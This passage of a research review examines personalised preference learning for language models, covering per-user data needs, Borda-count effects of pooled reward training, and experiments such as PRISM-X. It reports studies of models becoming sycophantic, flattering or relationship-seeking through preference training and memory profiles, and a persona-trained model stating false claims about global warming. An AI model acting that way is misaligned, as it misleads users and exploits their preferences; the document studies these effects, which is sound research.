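The user's own data becomes more accurate than the population average at n = s/t, which is 20 comparisons. Actual datasets have about that many comparisons per user or fewer. In the data that Ryan and colleagues filtered for personalisation research, the median user had 22 preference pairs in PRISM and 7 in Chatbot Arena. At 22, a separate model for each user would barely beat a pooled one, while the blend would halve the error. Personalised fine-tuning is designed to produce something like the blend, because it learns what is specific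 to each person alongside what everyone shares.

These figures are optimistic in two respects. First, they assume that taste has only one dimension. If the same total variance of 0.2 is spread evenly over ten independent traits, each trait has a variance of only 0.02, and a user's own data doesn't become more accurate than the population average until 200 comparisons. At 22 comparisons, the blend's total error is 0.180, only slightly below the population average's 0.200. Methods that describe users with a few shared components can avoid this problem only if tastes vary along a few directions.

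The formula also treats the comparisons as independent, but each PRISM participant's pairs are clustered in about six conversations. Someone who prefers the gentler reply at every turn of a conversation about a bereavement has revealed little about how they like spreadsheets explained. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If 22 pairs come from six conversations and ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 12 independent pairs. The error of the user's own estimate then rises to 0.33, which is higher than the population average's error, and the blend's error rises to 0.12.

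The blend can't do worse than the population average in expectation, as long as the developer gives the user's data the right weight. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* shows how the wrong weight can hurt. The study learned a population-wide scoring rule from Community Alignment, then fitted an individual adjustment for each of 60 new users. With five pairs per user, the adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because they fitted noise. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, since individual adjustments also gave no benefit for users with 200 pairs or more. That suggests a small t, at least for the kinds of difference this model could represent.

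The same crossover appears in more general theory. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, studied many users who each hold a small dataset. They proved that no method beats pooling everything by more than a constant factor when the variation between users is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, and that the same is true of training on each user's data alone when the variation is above it. A constant factor can still be a useful gain, such as the blend's halving of error at the crossover. The proof requires a training loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks do not have.

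Barreto and colleagues looked at how a developer should spend a fixed budget of comparisons. With m raters who each make n choices, the main term in their bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new users is proportional to

√[ (W/n + B) / m ]

W is how much the loss varies, on average, between one rater's choices, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more choices per rater reduces only the W term, so for a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. This works well for learning what users share, but a developer can learn almost nothing about a person from one choice, and so needs more from anyone the system is supposed to fit. Barreto and colleagues also show that when users agree, a model that can't tell them apart often needs fewer examples than one that can.

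### What pooled training learns when people disagree

The calculations above assume that pooled training learns the population's average preference. What it learns is slightly different. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The identity of the person choosing is one example, and the instructions they were following are another. They proved that, with hidden context, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

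BC(a) = the average, over all other replies b, of the probability that a random person prefers a to b

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies appears equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule.

The Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are only two replies, but with three or more, that favourite can lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Three of the five people like blue best, but red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on them would favour red. Without green in the data, it would favour blue. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend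 on which other replies the developer included.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling among the weaknesses that preference training inherits from the voting rule.

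The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, yet the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. In effect, training replaces each user's benefit with a percentile, the share of replies that this user likes less, so a reply that someone badly needs counts no more than one they like slightly better than the rest.

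This distortion disappears if disagreement affects every reply like random noise of the same size and shape, because the Borda count and the average benefit then put replies in the same order. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can recover the order of average benefit in every case from pooled, anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

They also found a practical effect in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, so the hidden context is the instruction rather than the person. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the unsafe reply in 4% of cases, compared with 25% for one trained on both sets.

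Recording who made each choice removes one source of hidden context. A reward model for a single user doesn't have to balance that person's strong preferences against other people's mild ones. A prompt can also reveal some of this context, as when a user asks about paying for college on a low income.

### How varied the users must be

Methods such as PReF also have to learn the shared scoring functions that users' weights multiply. Suppose the training data contains only Ana, who gives brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, and Cleo, whose weights are 2 and 6. If the learned functions rate a reply's brevity 3 points too high and its warmth 1 point too low, the errors cancel for both users, so no number of their choices would expose the mistake. When Ben joins as a new user with weights of 3 and 1, his score for the reply is 8 points too high. If he had been in the training data,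 his choices would have revealed the error.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalises this idea as the condition that users' weights must span every direction in which an error in the shared functions could change somebody's best reply. This holds whenever the weights vary in as many independent directions as there are functions, as they do for Ana and Ben but not for Ana and Cleo. Kang measures regret, the total benefit users lose because the system hasn't yet learned their best replies. When the condition holds, the regret of a system that simply acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang also proved that when the condition fails, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions.

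The result is less useful in practice than it sounds. It covers a fixed set of users, so it doesn't apply to a newcomer like Ben, for whom varied training data matters most. It also assumes that each user's best reply beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. Together with Kang's other technical assumptions, this appears to rule out the failing case. If two candidate models have nearly the same weights and no user's choices can distinguish them, they give nearly the same scores for every user, and the fixed margin means they pick the same best replies. Kang's theorem for training on a fixed dataset relies only on these assumptions, not on diversity.

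The amount of data is also unrealistic. Kang's main simulation had ten artificial users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, compared with a median of 22 pairs in the filtered PRISM data. The simulation used only a diverse group of users, so it doesn't test what happens when users are similar.

Barreto and colleagues offer more practical evidence that the shared functions should come from data that identifies the raters. They invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text. When they learned the shared functions without distinguishing the raters, fitting new weights to a user's choices was no better than the pooled model. Once they distinguished the raters, ten choices from a new user were enough to predict about 70% of that user's other preferences.

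### Should models learn personal or aggregate preferences?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against pooled training in general, partly because there is no neutral way to combine people's preferences. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once, but concedes that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The Borda result is better support because it identifies the voting rule that pooled training applies, usually without the developer choosing it.

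Gârbacea also argues that the disadvantages add up for people with unusual tastes, who may be in the minority on formality, detail and tone all at once. If users split 60–40 on each of the three, independently, a model that always follows the majority suits only 22% of users on all three and 6% on none.

Other parts of the case are weaker. A pooled model can pick up some context from the prompt, so Gârbacea overstates the problem in describing pooled training as "treating all requests as equivalent regardless of their context". Gârbacea also calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", meaning that some users gain and none lose, but this is true only if the system rarely misjudges the majority. In the earlier example with 70% accuracy, 18 people in every 100 were worse off.

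Gârbacea considers six objections, including that current models are good enough for most people. She replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that averages hide people who are badly served. Both points are fair, but they show only that a gain is possible. The objection concerns the size of the gain, so answering it requires the same people to compare personalised and non-personalised replies.

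Another objection is that personalisation would take too much computing power and data. The answer on computing power is convincing, since existing software can serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics chip. The answer on data is less convincing. Gârbacea suggests learning from a few examples and reusing opinion surveys, but a few examples leave a large error in any estimate of an individual's preferences, and surveys of what groups believe contain no choices between model replies. A related objection is that developers should improve general ability first. The answer given is that the two goals don't compete, which is mostly true of computing power but less true of paid raters' time, because a developer has to choose between hearing from more people and hearing more from each.

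Some critics doubt that preferences are stable enough to learn. Gârbacea answers that preferences over style and level of expertise are fairly stable, while others depend on the situation. She argues that this calls for "more sophisticated modeling, not less personalization". The distinction is sensible, and PRISM-X participants mostly stood by what they had written two years earlier. But a more sophisticated model requires estimating more from the same few choices. If someone wants brevity at work and detail at home, the developer has two values to estimate and perhaps half as much data for each.

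Gârbacea's reply to the objection about manipulation is the least persuasive. The objection is that a system that knows a person's weaknesses could exploit them, and Gârbacea responds that pooled models also manipulate people, by making them more alike. Uniform defaults may well do that, but they can't target one person's fears. Elsewhere, Gârbacea accepts that personalised persuasion is a distinct danger and proposes transparency, adversarial testing and profiles that users can inspect and delete.

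The last objection is that society needs shared standards for how AI systems behave. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level would adapt to the user while accuracy and safety stayed the same for everyone. On topics that involve people's values, personalisation would be allowed only under safeguards. This is a reasonable compromise, but it limits personalisation on the very topics where PRISM's designers expected people to disagree most. Gârbacea also wants open deliberation to decide where the bounds lie, which means combining many people's preferences into one rule.

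## What preference fine-tuning changes besides fit to the user

In PRISM-X, people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier picked one of four models' opening replies, talked with all four models, then rated and ranked them. They preferred both fine-tuned models to the base model and liked personalised prompting least. Preference training made replies longer, more detailed and more flattering. If most people like those changes, a model can win comparisons without having learned anything about the individual. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned models suited each person better.

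### Longer replies

All four models were instructed to answer in about 50 words. First replies averaged 262 characters (roughly 44 words) with personalised prompting, 306 (51 words) from the base model, and about 355 (59 words) from the fine-tuned models. Kirk and colleagues found that, among replies to the same message that scored equally on traits such as sycophancy, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen.

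At that rate, being 49 characters longer than the base model's replies would by itself produce an odds ratio of about 1.25. The actual ratios were 1.31 for pooled fine-tuning and 1.46 for personalised fine-tuning. Prompting produced replies 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which predicts an odds ratio of 0.82, and the actual ratio was 0.80. Length could therefore account for nearly all of prompting's disadvantage in first replies, most of pooled fine-tuning's advantage, and a little over half of personalised fine-tuning's advantage.

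Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length more directly by adding it to the statistical model that compares the four systems. The adjusted figures estimate how people would have judged the systems if all replies had been equally long. Each figure below is relative to the base model, before and after the adjustment.

| Measure | Personalised fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Personalised prompting |
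|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of first reply (odds ratio)** | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| **Ranked best after the conversation (odds ratio)** | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| **Rating out of 100 (points)** | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

Personalised fine-tuning keeps a statistically significant advantage on all three measures, although the 95% interval for first replies starts at 1.00. Pooled fine-tuning loses almost all of its advantage in first replies. Prompting's disadvantage is no longer significant in choices or rankings, but it is still significant in ratings.

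Personalised fine-tuning keeps some of its advantage after adjusting for reply length, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that individual data does more than lengthen replies. The figures support this only weakly. After the adjustment, the two fine-tuned models have the same odds ratio in the rankings, and each keeps a little under 60% of its lead in the ratings. They differ only on first replies, where the gap is about as small as it was before the adjustment, as expected given that their first replies were about equally long.

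The adjustment for length is only suggestive because nobody varied length on its own. People may choose a longer reply because it contains another suggestion or example they want, and adjusting for length then removes a real improvement along with any padding. People may also talk longer to a model they like, so preference can affect the length of a whole conversation, though not of the first reply. Half the participants received prompting on a Llama model with 70 billion weights instead of 8 billion, so the short replies from prompting may have had little to do with the information about the user. A cleaner experiment would show people the same reply at several lengths.

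### Flattery, warmth and detail

To measure more than length, Kirk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy covered excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a companion rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete content tailored to the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

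The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two systems for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher for specificity, but 0.11 lower for opinionatedness. These are modest shifts near the lower end of the scale. The highest average for sycophancy, from personalised fine-tuning, was only 3.09. A single model assigned these scores. Kirk and colleagues ran it three times on a sample of conversations and got very similar results, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that people would agree with it.

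With length and the other traits held constant, participants rated conversations 4.9 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no difference. Multiplying each figure by the change in that trait after fine-tuning gives a rough estimate of how much the trait contributed to the ratings.

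| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Contribution to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity** | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| **Length over the conversation, in hundreds of characters** | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| **Sycophancy** | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| **Relationship-seeking** | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to about 6 points. On average, the two fine-tuned models led the base model and prompting by 6.9 points, so these traits could account for most of the lead. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together make up about a quarter of it. These shares are approximate because the calculation assumes that the correlations are causal. Specificity, the largest contributor, is hard to dismiss as a side effect because the grader gave credit for tailoring a reply to the user's context.

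If most people like detailed and agreeable replies, a developer can learn this from pooled data without knowing who made each choice. This would help explain why pooled fine-tuning came so close to personalised fine-tuning. Personalised fine-tuning scored highest on average for sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity, so its small lead over pooled fine-tuning may come partly from showing more of the traits most people like.

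Kirk and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy builds up during a conversation. They took conversations with the fine-tuned models in which the participant wrote at least three messages, and had GPT-5.4 score each message separately. When a model reply scored one point higher, the participant's next message scored 0.06 points higher, and when a participant's message scored one point higher, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher. Both estimates control for the previous score of whoever wrote the message being predicted.

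People and models therefore reinforced each other's sycophancy, but only weakly. An extra point of sycophancy in a model's reply added less than 0.01 points to its next reply through its effect on the user, compared with 0.39 points directly. About 90% of participants' conversations had the lowest possible score for user sycophancy, so models had little to respond to. The grader was also given the earlier messages when scoring each new one, so a flattering reply may have affected later scores. Relationship-seeking showed a similar two-way pattern. Because the analysis left out the base model and prompting, it can't show whether fine-tuning strengthened either pattern.

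### What preference datasets reward

Fine-tuned models may become more sycophantic because people choose sycophantic replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three datasets. They had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with a claim by the user, and whether the claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the reply that agreed more in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the claim to the same degree.

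Much of the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply came from claims that deserved agreement, such as correct statements of fact, where preferring agreement means preferring accuracy. More worryingly, when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, which may make them more receptive to validation. The datasets differ too much to blame sycophancy on human preference data in general.

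The choice of raters also affects other traits, such as tone. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that Reddit users prefer informal replies while PRISM participants dislike them. A model fine-tuned on pooled preferences would therefore learn a different tone depending on which group supplied them, and neither tone would reflect what people in general prefer.

Training can amplify a small bias in the feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on scores from an AI judge. The judge's instructions came in matched pairs, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and the other emphasising its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the first kind of instructions gave undeserved agreement 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points. The researchers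 chose the 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, so the result shows that this effect can occur, but not how large it is in commercial models.

Reward models can also exaggerate what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. DPO fits the same kind of preference pairs and could pick up similar shortcuts.

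Developers can try to correct for length, the easiest of these features to measure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer replies in the HH-RLHF dataset, but length alone could not separate chosen replies from rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting only for length may make a model rely more on sycophancy and confident language, which also correlate with approval. Developers who shortened a fine-tuned model's replies would therefore need to check that the replies had not become more flattering.

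### Profiles and memory in the prompt

Personalised prompting had the lowest scores for sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity in PRISM-X, but its results are less reassuring in studies designed to provoke undeserved agreement.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then distilled each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave these profiles to several models along with ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. GPT-4o classed a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the writer was at fault.

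Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. The profiles raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively, while the students' full conversations had effects of only 12, 2 and 4 points. Full conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 25 points, but profiles did not change it significantly. Neither type of context had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

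Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. Two other results support this. Sycophancy did not depend on how accurately a model had understood the student's personality, and conversations with no information about the student also increased sycophancy in some models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the profile's content had a larger effect. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit undeserved agreement with a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models. Adding that person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of undeserved agreement by 7.0 points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because each message was tailored to one person, the matching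 profile may have given the models an unusually relevant reason to agree.

When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. Conversations with an invented person raised undeserved agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, and even when the message was written for a different person.

These findings don't contradict PRISM-X. Its participants chose their own topics, and most had no reason to ask whether they had behaved badly. The short replies that prompting produced also left less room for flattery. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested personalised fine-tuning, so their results can't show which strategy is riskier. But the small or absent effects in GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

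Sycophancy is sometimes hard to tell apart from successful personalisation. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations as context. The explanations moved closer to the student's politics only when the model could infer what those politics were. Many tests of personalisation would count this shift as success, since the reply fits the user better. Jain and colleagues call the shift "perspective sycophancy" when it is excessive, and acknowledge that what counts as excessive is a value judgement.

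Newer benchmarks focus on whether a stored fact should affect the answer at all. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as deference to a user's recorded beliefs or traits on a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions built on plausible but false memories to test whether a model rejects them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system ignores, limits or updates what it has stored when it should.

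### Preferences after weeks of use

PRISM-X participants spent as little as two minutes talking to the four models before judging them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and social, which they created by adjusting the model's internal activity.

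In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they reported more sadness when those conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference widened over the month. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed growing attachment alongside declining enjoyment. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

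First impressions therefore overstated how much people would later enjoy a warm model, and preference pairs consist largely of first impressions. The trial doesn't show that the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X would cause the same attachment. It compared versions that the researchers had deliberately made very different in warmth, and a rise of 0.63 on a ten-point scale may be too small to matter. Moderately warm versions also produced more engagement and attachment than the warmest ones.

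The same trial provides longer-term evidence on prompting. The researchers randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations. These participants rated the model's memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. Yet they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their wellbeing was no different after a month. They were slightly more inclined to see the AI as a friend, by 3 points, and to feel that AI seemed conscious, by 4.5. The model was given past chats, and a profile of how someone likes to receive answers might have had more effect.

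Evidence on prolonged exposure to sycophancy is newer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, includes a trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people with a sycophantic AI increasingly turned to it for answers to subjective personal questions over three weeks, while the rise among people with a balanced AI was not significant. A direct comparison found no difference between the trends, so the increase can't be attributed to sycophancy.

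*LLMs as Oracles* also shows that the wording of a question can change which reply people prefer. Users favoured a model's original replies over those of a DPO-trained version when asked for their immediate preference. They chose the DPO version more often when also asked to consider self-discovery, though not significantly more than half the time.

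## Other experiments in which people judged personalised replies

Personalised prompting did worst in PRISM-X, which used Llama models. Newer models might make better use of information about a user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models, and found little benefit from personalisation. However, the people who judged the replies were not the users they were written for.

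### Prompting with newer models

Zhang and colleagues divided personalised prompting into three steps. A model first uses past conversations to list a user's attributes, which are lasting facts or preferences such as "user prefers bullet-points". It then selects the attributes that matter for a new request, and finally writes a reply that takes them into account. Three annotators recruited through Prolific checked each step.

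The past conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so two people who share a connection may count as one user. Llama 3.3 extracted attributes for 47 of these users and for 30 invented users from three synthetic datasets. The annotators labelled 1,983 attributes as plausible, uncertain or unsupported. The share they labelled uncertain or unsupported was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones.

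In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. For example, it credited one user with five years of marketing experience that belonged to the fictional applicant in a cover letter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels to flag suspect attributes, then had the extracting model revise them. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90%.

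In the second step, the researchers took 41 requests from a separate dataset and paired each with four WildChat users. Annotators and models then decided whether each user attribute should affect the reply in any way. The annotators said yes for about 20% of attributes, and the models for 40% to 60%. Most annotators considered more than 60% of the models' selections irrelevant.

The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. The average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. The models therefore seem to share a tendency to use too much information, which combining several of them would not correct.

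One user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. A small Qwen model treated the user's creativity as relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples. After training on the annotators' judgements, it treated creativity as irrelevant because the definition should stay the same. Training raised the share of its selections that matched the annotators' majority view from 27% to 61%. But the annotators were also guessing, because nobody asked the WildChat users what they preferred. A creative person might well have liked the extra examples.

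In the last step, each model wrote one reply without any attributes and one with the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. The models didn't have to select the relevant attributes themselves, which they had just done badly. Annotators compared the two replies on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic reply) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one). The average rating was 3.18, and 54.6% of personalised replies were no better than the generic ones.

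That percentage includes ties, so it doesn't mean the annotators usually preferred the generic reply. The average score was slightly above the midpoint of 3, so personalisation helped a little overall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just above the midpoint, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it. These differences are uncertain because the annotators saw only 80 pairs of replies, an average of 16 per model.

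The rating procedure may also have understated the benefit. Annotators rated each attribute separately, and pairs had between four and five attributes on average. A reply that made good use of one attribute and had no reason to mention the others could receive one high rating and several neutral ones. A single overall judgement might have been more favourable.

The greater weakness is that the three annotators were judging on behalf of other people. They saw the same list of attributes as the model and had to guess everything else about the user. An outsider can notice that an opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning" adds nothing to a reply, but can't know whether the user would have wanted more detail. The annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.33. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their result is good evidence that models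 overuse personal information, but weaker evidence about how satisfied users would be.

Language models rated the same personalised replies higher than the annotators did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open models favoured replies that explicitly mentioned an attribute, while the annotators were almost indifferent to this. A developer who uses these models as judges to improve a prompt could therefore end up with replies that explicitly mention attributes more often but are no more useful.

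### Participants who judged replies made for them

The human studies of PReF and FSPO were closer to ordinary use. Participants chose between replies, the system used their choices to produce new replies, and the same participants then judged those.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mainly in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each volunteer chose between two replies to each of 30 requests. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate that volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one reply was personalised and the other was a standard GPT-4o reply. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts.

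Personalised replies had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the roughly 400 comparisons were independent, which suggests that the volunteers differed considerably. In a breakdown covering 25 of them, some chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues think PReF may not have captured what mattered to the second group, because it learned its scoring functions from simulated users who differed on only seven traits, such as length, formality and humour.

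The baseline was a generic model, so the 67% may partly reflect advantages other than personalisation. Scientists at two neighbouring universities may have similar tastes. If most of them like concise and confident replies, a system could beat standard GPT-4o by giving everyone that style, without learning anything about individuals.

The personalised replies also had an extra round of revision. Shenfeld and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite the standard reply in many styles and used PReF to pick the version that best matched the user's weights. Rewriting kept the two replies similar in content, but it may have improved the reply for any reader. Comparing each personalised reply with the version PReF would have picked for someone else would have controlled for both problems. Shenfeld and colleagues did compare PReF with a reward model trained on pooled preferences,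 but only with simulated users.

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on 11 questions with 50 people from Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants first chose between pairs of replies, and each person's choices went into the prompt of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FSPO. On new questions, participants preferred this model's replies to the base model's in 68.2% of comparisons. The base model had neither the FSPO training nor the participant's choices.

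Singh and colleagues fine-tuned another version of the Llama model to imitate replies expressing many different viewpoints from FSPO's training dataset, without giving it any information about users. FSPO beat this version 72.3% of the time, a larger margin than against the base model. This makes it less likely that the small FSPO model improved just by learning to write like the much larger models whose replies were in its training data.

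Imitating many viewpoints is still different from pooled fine-tuning on people's preferences. With simulated users, a model trained on pooled preferences was the strongest alternative to FSPO among systems without the user's full description. It did better than the base model with the same past choices in its prompt. The human study included neither model, so its results don't show how much of FSPO's advantage came from preference training in general, from the participant's choices, or from learning how to use those choices.

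The questions were also unusually well suited to personalisation. Singh and colleagues excluded questions about values and concentrated on recommendations, such as where to travel. In response to "What is a new hobby that I can pick up?", a person who preferred a quiet birthday dinner to a big party might be told about photography, which they can explore at their own pace. No single hobby suits everyone, but a balanced answer to a controversial question may satisfy people who disagree. The same method might therefore have produced a smaller gain for PRISM-X participants.

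### Training a model to follow a description

Prompting may work poorly because ordinary models are bad at using descriptions of people. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who said they were sober and preferred suggestions that didn't involve substances. When the user asked how to liven up a party, a model trained with DPO suggested hiring a bartender.

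Balepur and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training data. For each preference pair, a large Llama model wrote a short persona describing someone who would prefer the chosen reply, such as a user who values simplicity. They then trained a smaller Llama model with DPO on the pairs and personas together. The method doesn't need a record of who made each choice, because the personas are guesses based on the replies.

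In a pilot study, ten computer science students wrote three personas for each of 12 questions on subjects such as party planning and job searches. They rated replies from the persona-trained model and a model trained with ordinary DPO, both given the persona in the prompt. The persona-trained model scored significantly higher for tailoring its replies to the persona and about the same for answering the question.

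Both models had the same information, so the comparison isolates the effect of training a model to use a description. It doesn't measure the value of knowing a real person, because the students rated whether a reply fitted a persona they had written, not whether they would choose it for themselves.

The persona-trained model could also follow a persona too closely. When the persona was a liar who wanted to mislead others, the model wrote that the rate of global warming had been decreasing. Balepur and colleagues suggest training models to reject unsuitable personas, because their method assumes that every persona is harmless and relevant to the question.

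### Profiles and memory over five days

A single comparison can't show whether a stored profile becomes more useful as people return. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. All participants first completed a survey, which typically took 26 minutes, about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances.

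The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the model. One version's prompt included a persona that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the survey. Another received a daily updated summary of the participant's earlier conversations. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.

Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful participants found the AI and how close they felt to it. Personalisation did affect how participants shared information and responded to advice, and the effects differed between the survey persona and the conversation summaries. These effects matter for privacy and reliance on AI, but they don't show that participants liked the personalised replies more.

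The results resemble those of the four-week British trial, in which access to earlier conversations did not make a model more engaging, likeable or helpful. In both studies, each participant used only one version. Someone who has never seen the alternative may not notice when a model uses their profile well. PRISM-X participants, by contrast, saw all four models side by side.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a random participant from one group would give the model a higher rating than a random participant from the other about 58% of the time. That is close to the 59% win rate of personalised fine-tuning over the base model in PRISM-X, so the study could easily have missed a somewhat smaller benefit. It also had fewer people than planned, with an average of about 330 per group instead of 380.

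The topic may also have made stored information less useful. A person who spends 15 minutes describing a difficult relationship gives even the control version plenty of relevant information. A profile could make more difference to a one-line request, where the model would otherwise have no information about the user.

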